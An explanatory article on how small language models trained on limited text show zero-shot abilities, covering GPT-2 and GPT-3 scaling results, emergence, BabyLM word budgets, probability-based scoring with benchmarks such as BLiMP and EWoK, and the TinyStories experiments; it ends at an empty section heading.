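# Zero-shot abilities of small language models trained on limited data

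## What zero-shot ability, small models and limited data mean

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers train it to predict how real documents continue. A model has a *zero-shot* ability when it performs a task without having been trained for that task or shown examples of it, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or picking the grammatical sentence out of two. The best-known zero-shot abilities belong to very large models trained on trillions of words. Researchers have also looked for them in much smaller models, trained from scratch on between 10 million words and tens of billions of words or word-pieces of general text. Their results are relevant to the common claim that some abilities appear only in large models.

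### How a text predictor performs a task

A model that only predicts the next word can be used to judge whether a sentence expresses a good or a bad opinion. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) put the sentence inside a frame, "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", and compare the probability that the next word is "positive" with the probability that it is "negative". The word with the higher probability is the answer, even if both probabilities are low. If a model gave 3% to "positive", 1% to "negative" and the rest to other words, the answer would still be "positive".

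OpenAI tried a cruder version in 2018 with its first GPT model, in one of the early demonstrations of zero-shot ability. The researchers added "very" to the end of sentences from film reviews and checked whether the model rated "positive" or "negative" as the likelier next word. This method was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The same model reached 91.3% after training on labelled reviews. On similar tests, networks with random weights did no better than chance, so the ability came from the training text and not from the wording of the prompt. The model was trained on a few thousand books, about 5 GB of text, and had roughly 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. It now counts as a small model.

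*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-2, argued that learning to predict text can produce zero-shot ability, and its argument still underlies most work on the subject. A system for one task estimates p(output | input), while a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), where the task can be stated in ordinary words. Web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as an English article that quotes a French phrase and then translates it. A model that correctly predicts the translation has translated the phrase, so a perfect predictor of all text would also perfectly predict any text that is the answer to a task. Real models fall short of that, and the argument doesn't show how far short a small one will fall, or on which tasks. It does suggest that the content of the training text matters,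 since a model can learn little about translation from a corpus that contains no translations.

### Training, loss and perplexity

*Pretraining* is the stage in which a model starts from random weights and learns to predict words in a large body of text. The model processes that text as *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. At every position it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. The *loss* is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities over T tokens:

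loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(next token | preceding tokens)

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. If a model gave each correct token a probability of one in twenty, its loss would be about 3.0 and its perplexity 20, as though it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models that split text into tokens differently. The models also have to be tested on the same text, because any model has lower perplexity on easier text.

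Loss and perplexity measure how well a model predicts text, but getting it to perform a task takes a further step. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, ranks the options by how much task-specific material each one needs. *Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights by continuing training on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. *Few-shot* prompting puts worked examples in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 for GPT-3, without changing the weights. *Zero-shot* prompting uses no examples and gives the model at most an instruction or a template.

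Zero-shot performance can be a poor guide to few-shot performance, particularly in small models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues placed worked examples in a fill-in-the-blank format before each item. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4%, but the smallest model in the same series got worse by almost 20%. A small model can evidently do a task to some extent and still do worse when given examples.

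The literature uses "in-context learning" in a broad sense and a stricter one. Brown and colleagues used it as the general term for what a model does with its prompt, and divided it into zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) does the same. *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models* (Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues, 2024), which studies models with 1 million to 165 million parameters, describes solving tasks without fine-tuning as in-context learning, and its main results under that name are zero-shot scores. In the stricter sense, *few-shot in-context learning* means getting better at a task because of worked examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, so a zero-shot score is not evidence of it.

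For small models, it is safer to use "zero-shot" in the stricter sense, which keeps it distinct from in-context learning. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for papers for an annual competition in training on child-sized amounts of text, notes that in-context learning is hard to instil at this scale. Yet much of the competition's scoring consists of zero-shot comparisons between two pieces of text. If the two terms meant the same thing, the organisers would be testing for an ability they hardly expect to find.

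### How small, and how little text

A small model can still be trained on a large amount of data. The smallest GPT-3 model had 125 million parameters but was trained on 300 billion tokens. Studies of limited data also reduce the amount of training text, and many base that amount on how much language a child encounters. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, start from an estimate that children are exposed to 2 million to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. By age 12 that comes to between 24 million and 84 million words, which the organisers rounded up to a limit of 100 million. A smaller limit of 10 million words roughly matches a child's exposure in the first two to five years of life.

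Other groups have used more text but restricted its content. Muckatira and colleagues filtered a general corpus down to the vocabulary that adults use with children. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, filtered educational web pages down to what American elementary schools teach, and still had 88 billion tokens.

| Training text | What it is | Model sizes (parameters) | Source |
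|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | A child's first two to five years | Entrants choose | Warstadt and colleagues |
| 100 million words | A generous estimate of exposure up to adolescence | Entrants choose | Warstadt and colleagues |
| About 2.1 billion tokens | General text, with and without a filter for child-directed vocabulary | 1 million to 165 million | Muckatira and colleagues |
| About 22 billion tokens | General text, filtered for child-directed vocabulary | 100 million and 165 million | Muckatira and colleagues |
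| 88 billion tokens | Web text at elementary-school level | 0.6 billion to 5 billion | Li and colleagues |
| 300 billion tokens | Web text, books and Wikipedia, for GPT-3 | 125 million to 175 billion | Brown and colleagues |
| 2 trillion tokens | Training text of Gemma 2B, a Google model | About 2 billion | Li and colleagues |

The number of tokens per word depends on the tokenizer. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) reports about 19.5 million tokens for the 10-million-word BabyLM corpus of 2026, or 1.95 per word. At that rate, the 100-million-word budget is about 195 million tokens, less than a tenth of the smaller corpus that Muckatira and colleagues used, and the range from the top of the table down to 88 billion tokens spans a factor of about 4,500. "Limited data" therefore covers very different amounts of data, and a result at one end of the range may not hold at the other.

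The number of passes over the training text also matters. Muckatira and colleagues made one pass, while BabyLM entrants may make several. The 2026 BabyLM leaderboard accepts models that have processed up to ten times the word budget, counting repeats.

### What "without specialised data" rules out

The training text has to be general, meaning that nobody wrote or selected it to teach the skill under test. This excludes labelled examples of the task, *instruction data* (requests paired with good responses, which developers use to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant), and purpose-made lessons. Muckatira and colleagues mention a 2023 project by Gunasekar and others that trained fairly small models on filtered code and synthetic textbooks and then tested them on coding. The result is useful for understanding how to teach models, but it provides little evidence of what they learn from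 predicting ordinary text alone.

The distinction between tasks a model has and hasn't seen in training is not sharp. Jurafsky and Martin point out that web text naturally contains question-and-answer pages, translations, and documents alongside their summaries. Radford and colleagues argue that zero-shot ability comes from such examples, so on their view the examples can't disqualify a corpus. Test questions in the training text are a problem, however, because they inflate the score. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps from GPT-3's training text, but later found that a bug had left some in, and they could not afford to train the model again. They judged the effect minimal on most of their tests. Small corpora are easier to check for test questions because anyone can search all of the text.

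Stories written by a larger model are hard to classify as limited data. The TinyStories corpus, which Eldan and Li generated with GPT-4 in 2023, consists of simple stories and contains no instructions or test items. But GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of text, and its choices of plot and vocabulary pass on some of what it learned. The BabyLM organisers let entrants use text from an approved outside model but count every word of it toward the entrants' word limit. Entrants may train on the outside model's output probabilities (a technique called distillation) only if the model's own training words count as well. These rules are workable but slightly arbitrary, since the outside model may have trained on anything. Machine-written stories seem to be fair evidence of what a small model has the capacity to learn, but they are weaker evidence of how little human writing it needs.

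### How GPT-2 and GPT-3 tied ability to size

The association between zero-shot ability and scale comes largely from two OpenAI papers. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues trained four models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 GB of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They called model capacity "essential to the success of zero-shot task transfer" and reported that performance rose log-linearly, meaning by a similar amount each time model size grew by the same factor. Accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 46.0% in the smallest model to 63.2% in the largest.

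In the same 2019 results, some zero-shot abilities depended on model size far more than others. Size mattered less on the Children's Book Test, where a model picks which of ten words fills a gap. The smallest model got 87.7% of common nouns right, and the largest got 93.3%.

GPT-3 extended the series to eight models, the largest with 175 billion parameters. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot scores improved steadily with size and few-shot scores improved faster. Brown and colleagues cautioned that the average was not a rigorous measure, but the view persisted that large models learn from examples in the prompt and small ones mostly do not. Neither paper varied the training text. All eight GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens of the same mixture, so the comparison shows how size matters for that mixture, but not how a small model would perform if trained on different text.

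### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As scale (training compute or number of parameters) increases, scores stay near chance up to some threshold and then climb well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3's ability to add and subtract three-digit numbers appeared at 13 billion parameters. Scores on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences stayed at chance until PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

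Most abilities on the list of emergent abilities involve few-shot prompts, fine-tuning, or special techniques such as having the model write out its reasoning, so a small model that passes a zero-shot grammar test does not contradict the list. A small model would count as evidence against emergence only if it could do something that, among models trained on ordinary text, larger ones can do and similarly small ones cannot.

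Wei and colleagues write that abilities may emerge with fewer parameters or less compute when the training data are better, so they do not claim that any ability requires a fixed size. They cite 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance while models of 137 billion and 175 billion parameters scored near it. Better data and changes to the architecture were both possible reasons, and no experiment had separated them. They also note that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, a point that led to a later dispute over whether emergence is real.

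Muckatira and colleagues asked whether small models lack zero-shot abilities only because they have too little capacity, or would show them if the language were simpler. Li and colleagues found that enlarging their model from 0.6 billion to 5 billion parameters made essentially no difference on eighth-grade mathematics, which their training text left out, though a model of the same size did better after training on unfiltered text. A low score can also come from the test. Radford and colleagues raised GPT-2's score on LAMBADA from 52.7% to 63.2% without changing the model, by blocking common words that were unlikely to end a sentence. A small model may therefore fail a zero-shot test because of its size, its data or the test itself.

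## How ability is scored without task training

Evaluators seldom have small models write out an answer. A model trained only to continue text has not practised following instructions, so a wrong or irrelevant reply may mean only that the prompt was unfamiliar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". That model could have learned English sentence structure as well as any other and still fail to answer "Is this sentence grammatical?"

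In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) measured how much the scoring method matters by testing 20 models, with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the same everyday facts in three ways. They compared the probabilities each model gave to sentences, had it rate a scenario's plausibility from 1 to 5, and had it choose the better of two contexts by number. Comparing probabilities gave the highest accuracy in nearly all cases, even though the prompts for ratings and choices included two worked examples and the researchers restricted the output to valid answers. The gap was wider for the smaller models, which were still larger than most models trained on limited data.

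The BabyLM organisers considered replacing their compute-intensive fine-tuning tasks with zero-shot prompts, but decided against it because in-context learning is weak at this scale. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, cite earlier evidence that the network components behind in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

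### Comparing probabilities step by step

The usual alternative is to compare probabilities, as in the earlier choice between "positive" and "negative", but with answers of any length. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, describe the procedure they used for models with 28 million to 500 million parameters. The evaluator puts the question or context into the test's standard format, adds one candidate answer, and sums the log probabilities of that candidate's tokens:

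score(candidate) = Σ log p(token k | context, earlier tokens of the candidate)

The evaluator repeats this for every candidate and counts the one with the highest total as the model's answer. The procedure involves no random sampling, so a given model always gets the same score.

In grammar tests, the candidates are usually whole sentences with no separate context. The best-known test is *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It consists of *minimal pairs*, pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, with only one sentence in each pair acceptable. One example is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Suppose a tokenizer splits "annoys" into "annoy" and "s", and a model gives each token the probability below (the numbers are invented).

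| Sentence | The | cats | annoy | s | Tim | Sum of logs | Sum ÷ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cats annoy Tim | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.001 | – | 0.004 | −21.64 | −5.41 |
| The cats annoys Tim | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.005 | −23.03 | −4.61 |

The correct sentence has the higher sum, so the model gets this pair right. Its probability is four times that of the incorrect sentence.

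Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the choice. The incorrect sentence has an extra token, "s", which is much easier to predict than the others and so raises the average. Evaluators divide by length because every additional token multiplies the total probability by a number below one, so a plain sum favours short answers. This correction is reasonable when one option has three words and another has twelve, but it can make the scoring worse when the two are nearly identical. Warstadt and colleagues used the plain sum for BLiMP, while *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, uses the log probability per token, so two published BLiMP scores for one model may differ slightly.

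A sum over the whole sentence also includes the words after the error. In the example, "Tim" is slightly more likely after the wrong verb, so the correct sentence comes out four times as likely as the wrong one instead of five. Warstadt and colleagues checked how much this matters by comparing only the probability of the critical word after a shared beginning. The two methods gave similar averages, but a model called Transformer-XL did much worse on agreement when they scored full sentences, apparently because the irrelevant endings often changed which sentence scored higher.

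*Masked* models, such as Google's BERT, need a different method. They are trained to restore hidden tokens using the words on both sides, so they don't provide the probability of a token given only the earlier ones. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (Meyer, 2026) describes how the BabyLM evaluation program scores sentences with these models. The program hides one token at a time, records the log probability that the model gives to the hidden token, and adds up the results for all the tokens. The sum, called a *pseudo-log-likelihood*, is not the sentence's actual log probability, but it can still be used to rank two sentences.

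Scores from masked models and next-word models are only roughly comparable. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) found in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that masked models do better on BLiMP. Part of that lead may come from the scoring, which gives a masked model the words on both sides of each gap.

### What the main tests contain

| Test | What the model has to pick out | Options | Chance level |
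|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | The acceptable sentence | 2 | 50% |
| EWoK | The context that fits a statement | 2 | 50% |
| Entity Tracking (BabyLM version) | What a box contains after several moves | 5 | 20% |
| COMPS | The sentence that assigns a property correctly | 2 | 50% |
| PIQA | The workable way to reach a practical goal | 2 | 50% |
| ARC-Easy | The answer to a school science question | Usually 4 | About 25% |
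| COPA | The likelier cause or effect of an event | 2 | 50% |

A program generated BLiMP's 67 sets of 1,000 pairs from templates that linguists wrote. The sets fall into 12 categories, from subject-verb agreement to the rules for words such as "ever", which need a negative or similar setting. Twenty people judged five pairs from each set. Individuals agreed with the official answer 88.6% of the time, and the majority agreed with it 96.4% of the time. The BabyLM competition uses 88.6% as its human baseline, but Bazin and colleagues suggest that 96.4% may be more accurate, since each person judged only 335 pairs and a model has to judge 67,000. Individual accuracy also varied by category, from 83.9% to 97.5%, so the same model score can match people in one category and be well below them in another.

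The standard simple baseline on BLiMP is a *5-gram* model, which predicts each word from the previous four using counts of word sequences in a corpus. With counts from 3.1 billion tokens, it scored 61.2% overall, ranging from 36.9% on ellipsis (leaving out words the reader can supply) to 79.5% on irregular verb forms. Warstadt and colleagues took the low overall score as a sign that local word patterns alone probably can't solve the test.

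EWoK tests basic knowledge of the physical and social world. Each item has two contexts and two statements. In one item, the contexts are "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left" and "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right", and the statements are "The piano is right of Ali" and "The piano is left of Ali". The evaluator compares the probability the model gives each statement after the two contexts. The model earns half a point for each statement that is more probable after its matching context. Because the statement stays the same, its length and the frequency of its words can't decide the result. The published set has 4,374 items in 11 domains.

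People scored 95% on EWoK, and the best of the 20 models scored 80%. A baseline that ignored word order and matched contexts to statements by word similarity scored 39%. Human mistakes explain some of the gap between 95% and 100%. For instance, raters often accepted that a bakery to the north of someone is to the south once that person has turned round. Ivanova and colleagues also found a few odd items, such as one in which nobody can see a large cooler inside a car.

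In Entity Tracking, a text lists the contents of several numbered boxes, describes objects going in and out, and then states what one box contains. In the original test, the model wrote the contents itself. The BabyLM organisers turned this into a choice among five continuations, as Charpentier and colleagues describe. They made the wrong ones by copying the box's earlier contents, a neighbouring box's contents or the result of the latest action, or by adding, removing and swapping objects at random. A model that only repeats recent text should therefore do badly. Some models score below the 20% expected from guessing. Meyer reports 16.9% for a GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words. A score below chance can mean that the model consistently prefers one kind of wrong answer, perhaps copied lists or short ones.

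COMPS tests whether a model applies the properties of a category to its members, using invented words so that the model can't have memorised the answer. An item might compare "A dax is a duck. Therefore, a dax has feathers" with "A dax is a goat. Therefore, a dax has feathers."

PIQA, ARC-Easy and COPA cover everyday reasoning, with more varied wording than the template-based tests. The "PIQA" column in the 2026 BabyLM results contains scores from the English part of a newer test, Global PIQA. Meyer gives a chance level of 37.5% for that part, so a score of 40% is slightly better than guessing there but would be well below chance on the original PIQA.

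### Whether minimal pairs measure grammar

Some linguists object to testing models by comparing pairs of sentences, because people can judge a sentence without seeing a second version of it. Leivada and others argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but no cut-off does so for language models.

Hu and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a cut-off, because a sentence's probability depends on what it says as well as on whether it is grammatical. They write m for the message and g for whether the writer expresses it grammatically (1) or with an error (0):

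P(sentence) = Σ P(sentence | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over m and g

Suppose writers make an error with a small probability ε, and K different errors are possible. The correct sentence for a message m then has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε), and a version with one particular error has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε)ε/K. P(m) cancels in the ratio of the two, which is K/ε. With ten possible errors and an error rate of 1%, the correct sentence would be 1,000 times as probable as the incorrect one, however common or strange the message.

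When two sentences have different messages, the more probable one may be ungrammatical. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they had predicted, probability was poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they were unpaired, but differences in probability within pairs correlated with differences in human judgements.

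Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences seems a good way to avoid needing a cut-off. But it works only when the sentences mean nearly the same thing, and it doesn't show what the model has learned that makes one more probable. The model could have learned a rule of grammar or a superficial pattern that happens to give the same answers.

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, showed that superficial patterns can be enough to score well on BLiMP. They wrote simple rules for its 67 sets that use only word positions, word endings or the presence of particular words. The rules averaged 84.35% and solved 14 sets perfectly. In the sets on subject-verb agreement, the subject is always the first noun, so a rule can simply match the verb to that noun. On Zorro, a similar test limited to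 words that children hear, such rules reached 93.97%. One Zorro set requires only picking the sentence that contains "more" or "fewer".

These figures show that a score in the mid-80s, about the level of the best models trained on 100 million words, is possible without any representation of sentence structure. They are not quite baselines that a model has to beat, because the researchers could see the test items when they wrote the rules, while a language model has to learn any such rule from ordinary text.

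A fairer comparison gives the simple method and the neural network the same training text. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues did this with BabyBERTa, a small masked model trained on about 5 million tokens of speech to children. They built two 5-gram models from the same text, one using its words and the other their parts of speech. BabyBERTa averaged 78.91% on Zorro and the word-based model 63.44%, but at least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets and on about a third of BLiMP's.

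In their 2019 BLiMP paper, Warstadt and colleagues cautioned against treating a good result as proof of humanlike knowledge, and advised considering several sets before concluding that a model has learned a rule. Their example concerns questions and similar clauses, in which a word such as "what" goes with a gap later on ("I know what you ate"). Models usually chose correctly when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed, but failed when it had a gap it shouldn't have. A model that had learned how the word and the gap go together should choose correctly in both cases.

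The two groups also disagree about implausible sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", which BLiMP's templates sometimes produce. Warstadt and colleagues argue that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability still reflects grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues answer that implausibility could interact with the grammatical point being tested, as it can in human judgements. They prefer a collection of plausible, hand-written sentences from a linguistics journal and a textbook. On 2,391 pairs from that collection, a model that counts three-word sequences, with its scores corrected for word frequency and sentence length, did about as well as BabyBERTa. Either test may be defensible, but a small model's advantage over a counting model clearly depends on which test the evaluator uses.

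### How a score can mislead

The chance level is calculated as if correct answers were spread evenly over the options. If they aren't, a model can beat chance by always giving the most common answer. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the more common answer is right 64.0% of the time. In MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, it is right 68.1% of the time. BabyLM uses both tests only with fine-tuning, but the problem is at least as serious in zero-shot scoring, where a model may rate "yes" above "no" regardless of the question. Even tests made of minimal pairs can be unbalanced. In one Zorro set, always choosing "himself" over "herself" scores slightly more than 50%.

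Luck also affects scores. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent items, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that guesses between two options scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points on a 100-item test and 1.6 points on a 1,000-item test. About 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60% on the shorter test, and between 47% and 53% on the longer one. A score of 57% is therefore weak evidence of ability with 100 items but strong evidence with 1,000.

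Items from a template are not independent, so the formula can make a result look too precise. It gives an error of about 0.2 points for BLiMP's 67,000 pairs, but the 1,000 pairs in a set share a structure, so a model that gets one right tends to get many others right. Small changes of wording can also affect scores. Ivanova and colleagues made five versions of EWoK that differed only in details such as names and objects, and two models' scores varied by 7 points between versions. The formula also leaves out variation between training runs, which researchers have to measure by training the same model several times.

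Raw scores on tests with different numbers of options are hard to compare. *Chance-centred accuracy* puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

chance-centred accuracy = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance)

A model with 256 million parameters that Velasco and Roque trained on ordinary web text scored 61.0% on PIQA and 42.1% on ARC-Easy. After correcting for guessing, the scores are 22% and 23%, so the model did about equally well relative to chance and a perfect score on both tests, despite its much higher raw score on PIQA. The correction also magnifies sampling error, doubling it on a test with two options.

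Averages over several tests can hide how much of a score comes from guessing. In Meyer's results, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words averaged 46.5% over six zero-shot tests, while guessing would have averaged 42.9%.

The correction works only if the chance level is right. Velasco and Roque compare their results with a chance level of 20% on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion of ARC-Easy. But most ARC questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and all of their models scored below that.

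Results depend on the answer format too. When Ivanova and colleagues had models rate plausibility from 1 to 5, they gave half credit for ties, which a model could earn by producing the same number every time. Without that credit, the best model on this task, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, fell to 59%. MPT-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, fell to 2%, although the two models did about equally well when the researchers compared probabilities. Comparing probabilities can also distort results, because common words get higher probabilities than rare ones and a right answer can lose probability to synonyms that aren't among the options. For example, if "sofa" is the right answer, some of its probability might go to "couch".

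### Grading free text with a larger model

Choosing between fixed options reveals little about how well a model writes, so Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, had GPT-4 grade a small model's writing. They wrote about 50 story openings, most of which stop mid-sentence, and had the small model complete each one ten times, with some randomness. GPT-4 received each opening and completion as a pupil's exercise. It first wrote an assessment, then gave marks out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening, and guessed the pupil's age. Eldan and Li averaged the marks over all the completions.

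In one example from TinyStories, a girl finds a box of decorations in the attic, and the opening breaks off during a storm. A model with about 28 million parameters continued the story with the family hiding under a tree until the sun came out. GPT-4 scored the continuation 8 for grammar, 7 for creativity and 7 for consistency, and estimated the writer's age at 10 to 12. GPT-4's written feedback was that the decorations had dropped out of the story. A minimal pair can't detect this kind of failure because it takes several paragraphs to appear. Scoring each quality separately also showed that grammar levelled off earlier in training than consistency and creativity.

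The marks have no chance level, so they can be interpreted only by comparison with other marks. GPT-4's own completions received 8.75 for grammar and 8.21 for creativity, which suggests that the practical maximum is below 10. Eldan and Li therefore also reported marks on a scale from the weakest model to GPT-4.

Averaging over hundreds of completions reduces random error but not bias, and GPT-4 may well be a biased grader, because it helped write the small models' training stories and may favour writing that resembles its own. That would put models trained on ordinary web text at a disadvantage. GPT-4 can also give a good mark to a passage copied from the training text, so researchers have to check for overlap separately. If OpenAI changes or withdraws GPT-4, nobody can repeat the measurement exactly.

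A good grade also reveals little about zero-shot ability in the strict sense, because it measures how well these models continue simple stories, which is what they were trained to do.

### What a score has to beat

A score should first exceed chance by at least two standard errors, and also exceed the score from always giving the same answer. The GPT-2 model that Meyer tested after 10 million words of training scored 50.6% on EWoK. Even with all 4,374 items, the standard error near 50% is about 0.8 points, so this result is not evidence of world knowledge.

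The same model's 65.2% on BLiMP is far above chance, but only 4 points above the 5-gram model's 61.2%. The 5-gram model was built from much more text, so the right comparison would be a 5-gram model built from the same 10 million words. If the network still scored higher, it would have learned something about grammar beyond short word sequences. To show knowledge of a particular rule, it would also have to succeed on several sets that test the rule in different ways, including some where the superficial cue points to the wrong answer. Human scores are a useful upper reference, but a small model can have a real ability and still score well below them.

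## Experiments that simplify the training language

Ordinary text may be too broad for small models. A model trained on Wikipedia has to learn an enormous number of names, dates and technical terms along with the grammar, and a small model may not have the capacity to learn all of it. If that is why small models fail, narrowing the language should make some abilities appear in smaller models. Researchers have tested this by having large models write simple stories and by filtering ordinary text down to the words adults use with children.

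### Writing a simpler language

Eldan and Li built TinyStories because models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely write more than a few coherent words, even after extensive training. They wanted a corpus that kept the grammar, everyday facts and simple reasoning of ordinary text but dropped most of its variety, so they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short stories in words a three-year-old would probably understand.

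Repeatedly asking for a children's story produces a very repetitive corpus, even with plenty of randomness. Eldan and Li therefore compiled a list of about 1,500 basic words. For each request, they randomly chose a verb, a noun and an adjective that the story had to use, along with features such as dialogue, a plot twist or a moral. In one case, the story had to include the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", some dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl and her box of decorations, and at the end of the story the roof falls on the decorations.

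### What appeared at which size

Most of the models had between 1 million and 33 million parameters. Eldan and Li varied the models' width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) and depth (the number of layers, or successive processing steps). They then had each model continue stories and used GPT-4 to mark the results out of ten.

| Model | Parameters | Width | Layers | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
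|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | About 1 million | 64 | 8 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| TinyStories | About 2.5 million | 128 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| TinyStories | About 8 million | 256 | 8 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| TinyStories | About 28 million | 512 | 8 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| TinyStories | About 21 million | 1,024 | 1 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| GPT-2 small | 125 million | – | – | 5.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
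| GPT-2 large | 774 million | – | – | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | – | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

Eldan and Li's models learned grammar at smaller sizes than consistency or creativity. The model with 1 million parameters already scored higher on grammar than the smallest GPT-2, which has over 100 times as many parameters, but it often lost track of the story. Consistency with the story's opening improved quickly over the next two model sizes. Creativity remained well below GPT-4's level even in the largest model they trained, which had about 80 million parameters.

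Eldan and Li's results look more like steady improvement in consistency than a threshold, although they write that consistency "emerges" when the width goes from 64 to 128. With eight layers, the consistency score rises from 4.5 to 7.1 between those widths, but they tested none in between. With two layers, it rises by similar amounts at two successive increases in width, from 2.4 to 4.8 and then to 7.2. At a width of 64, adding layers raises it gradually from 2.4 to 4.8.

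Depth mattered more for consistency than for grammar. The 21-million-parameter model with one layer matched the 8-million-parameter model with eight layers on grammar but did worse on consistency. Width seemed to matter more for facts. On a set of short prompts, the one-layer model got some facts right but failed every prompt that depended on tracking the context. The narrowest model got no facts right but succeeded on some of the context prompts.

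These short prompts are the study's closest equivalent to a zero-shot test, because each has a right or at least a sensible answer. In one, Lily likes cats and dogs, asks her mother for a dog and is refused, and the prompt ends with "so instead she asked". The 28-million-parameter model continued with "her dad for a cat", while the 2.5-million model had Lily ask her mother for a dog again. When asked whether cows can fly, the 8-million model answered yes and the 28-million model answered no.

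Larger models usually did better, but not on every prompt. The 8-million-parameter model answered that people in France speak French, while the 28-million-parameter model answered English. A 33-million-parameter model had a boy greet his mother just after the prompt had placed her away from home, a mistake that three smaller models avoided. Eldan and Li used only 24 of these prompts and show one continuation per model for each, generated without random sampling. The results show that models this small can sometimes draw a simple inference, but they are too few to establish the size at which models start to do so reliably.

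### The comparison with GPT-2 XL

Eldan and Li also compared their models with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In one prompt, Tom serves Jane some soup and she makes a face. In the 28-million-parameter model's continuation, the soup is too bitter, and Tom apologises and offers her bread and cheese. In GPT-2 XL's continuation, the soup is "too old", and Tom angrily tells Jane that her soup has to be "fresh like your daughter". In another prompt, a man tries to take a girl's cat. In GPT-2 XL's continuation, he threatens her in nearly identical sentences with court, jail, the hospital, the morgue and the crematorium.

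GPT-2 XL was at a disadvantage in these examples because it was trained on all kinds of web pages, while the prompts resemble the only kind of text the small models were trained on. Eldan and Li also always chose the most likely next token, which tends to make models repeat themselves. On the short factual prompts, GPT-2 XL did correctly answer that people in France speak French. The graded comparison is more systematic, but the largest GPT-2 model it includes is GPT-2 large. The model with 2.5 million parameters scored higher on all three qualities than GPT-2 large, which is 300 times its size, after Eldan and Li had cut off GPT-2's continuations wherever they began to repeat. This is good evidence that a few million parameters are enough for the grammar of simple stories, but it doesn't show much about how the two models would compare on anything else.

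The models' sizes depend on whether the count includes the *embedding table*, which holds a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) include it in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, and so put the released 33-million model at 68 million parameters. That model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, although Eldan and Li write that they kept only the 10,000 most common. With the full vocabulary, the table would add about 3 million parameters to the 1-million model. The models are tiny by either count, but the choice affects claims about the smallest model that can write English.

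### Whether the models copy their stories

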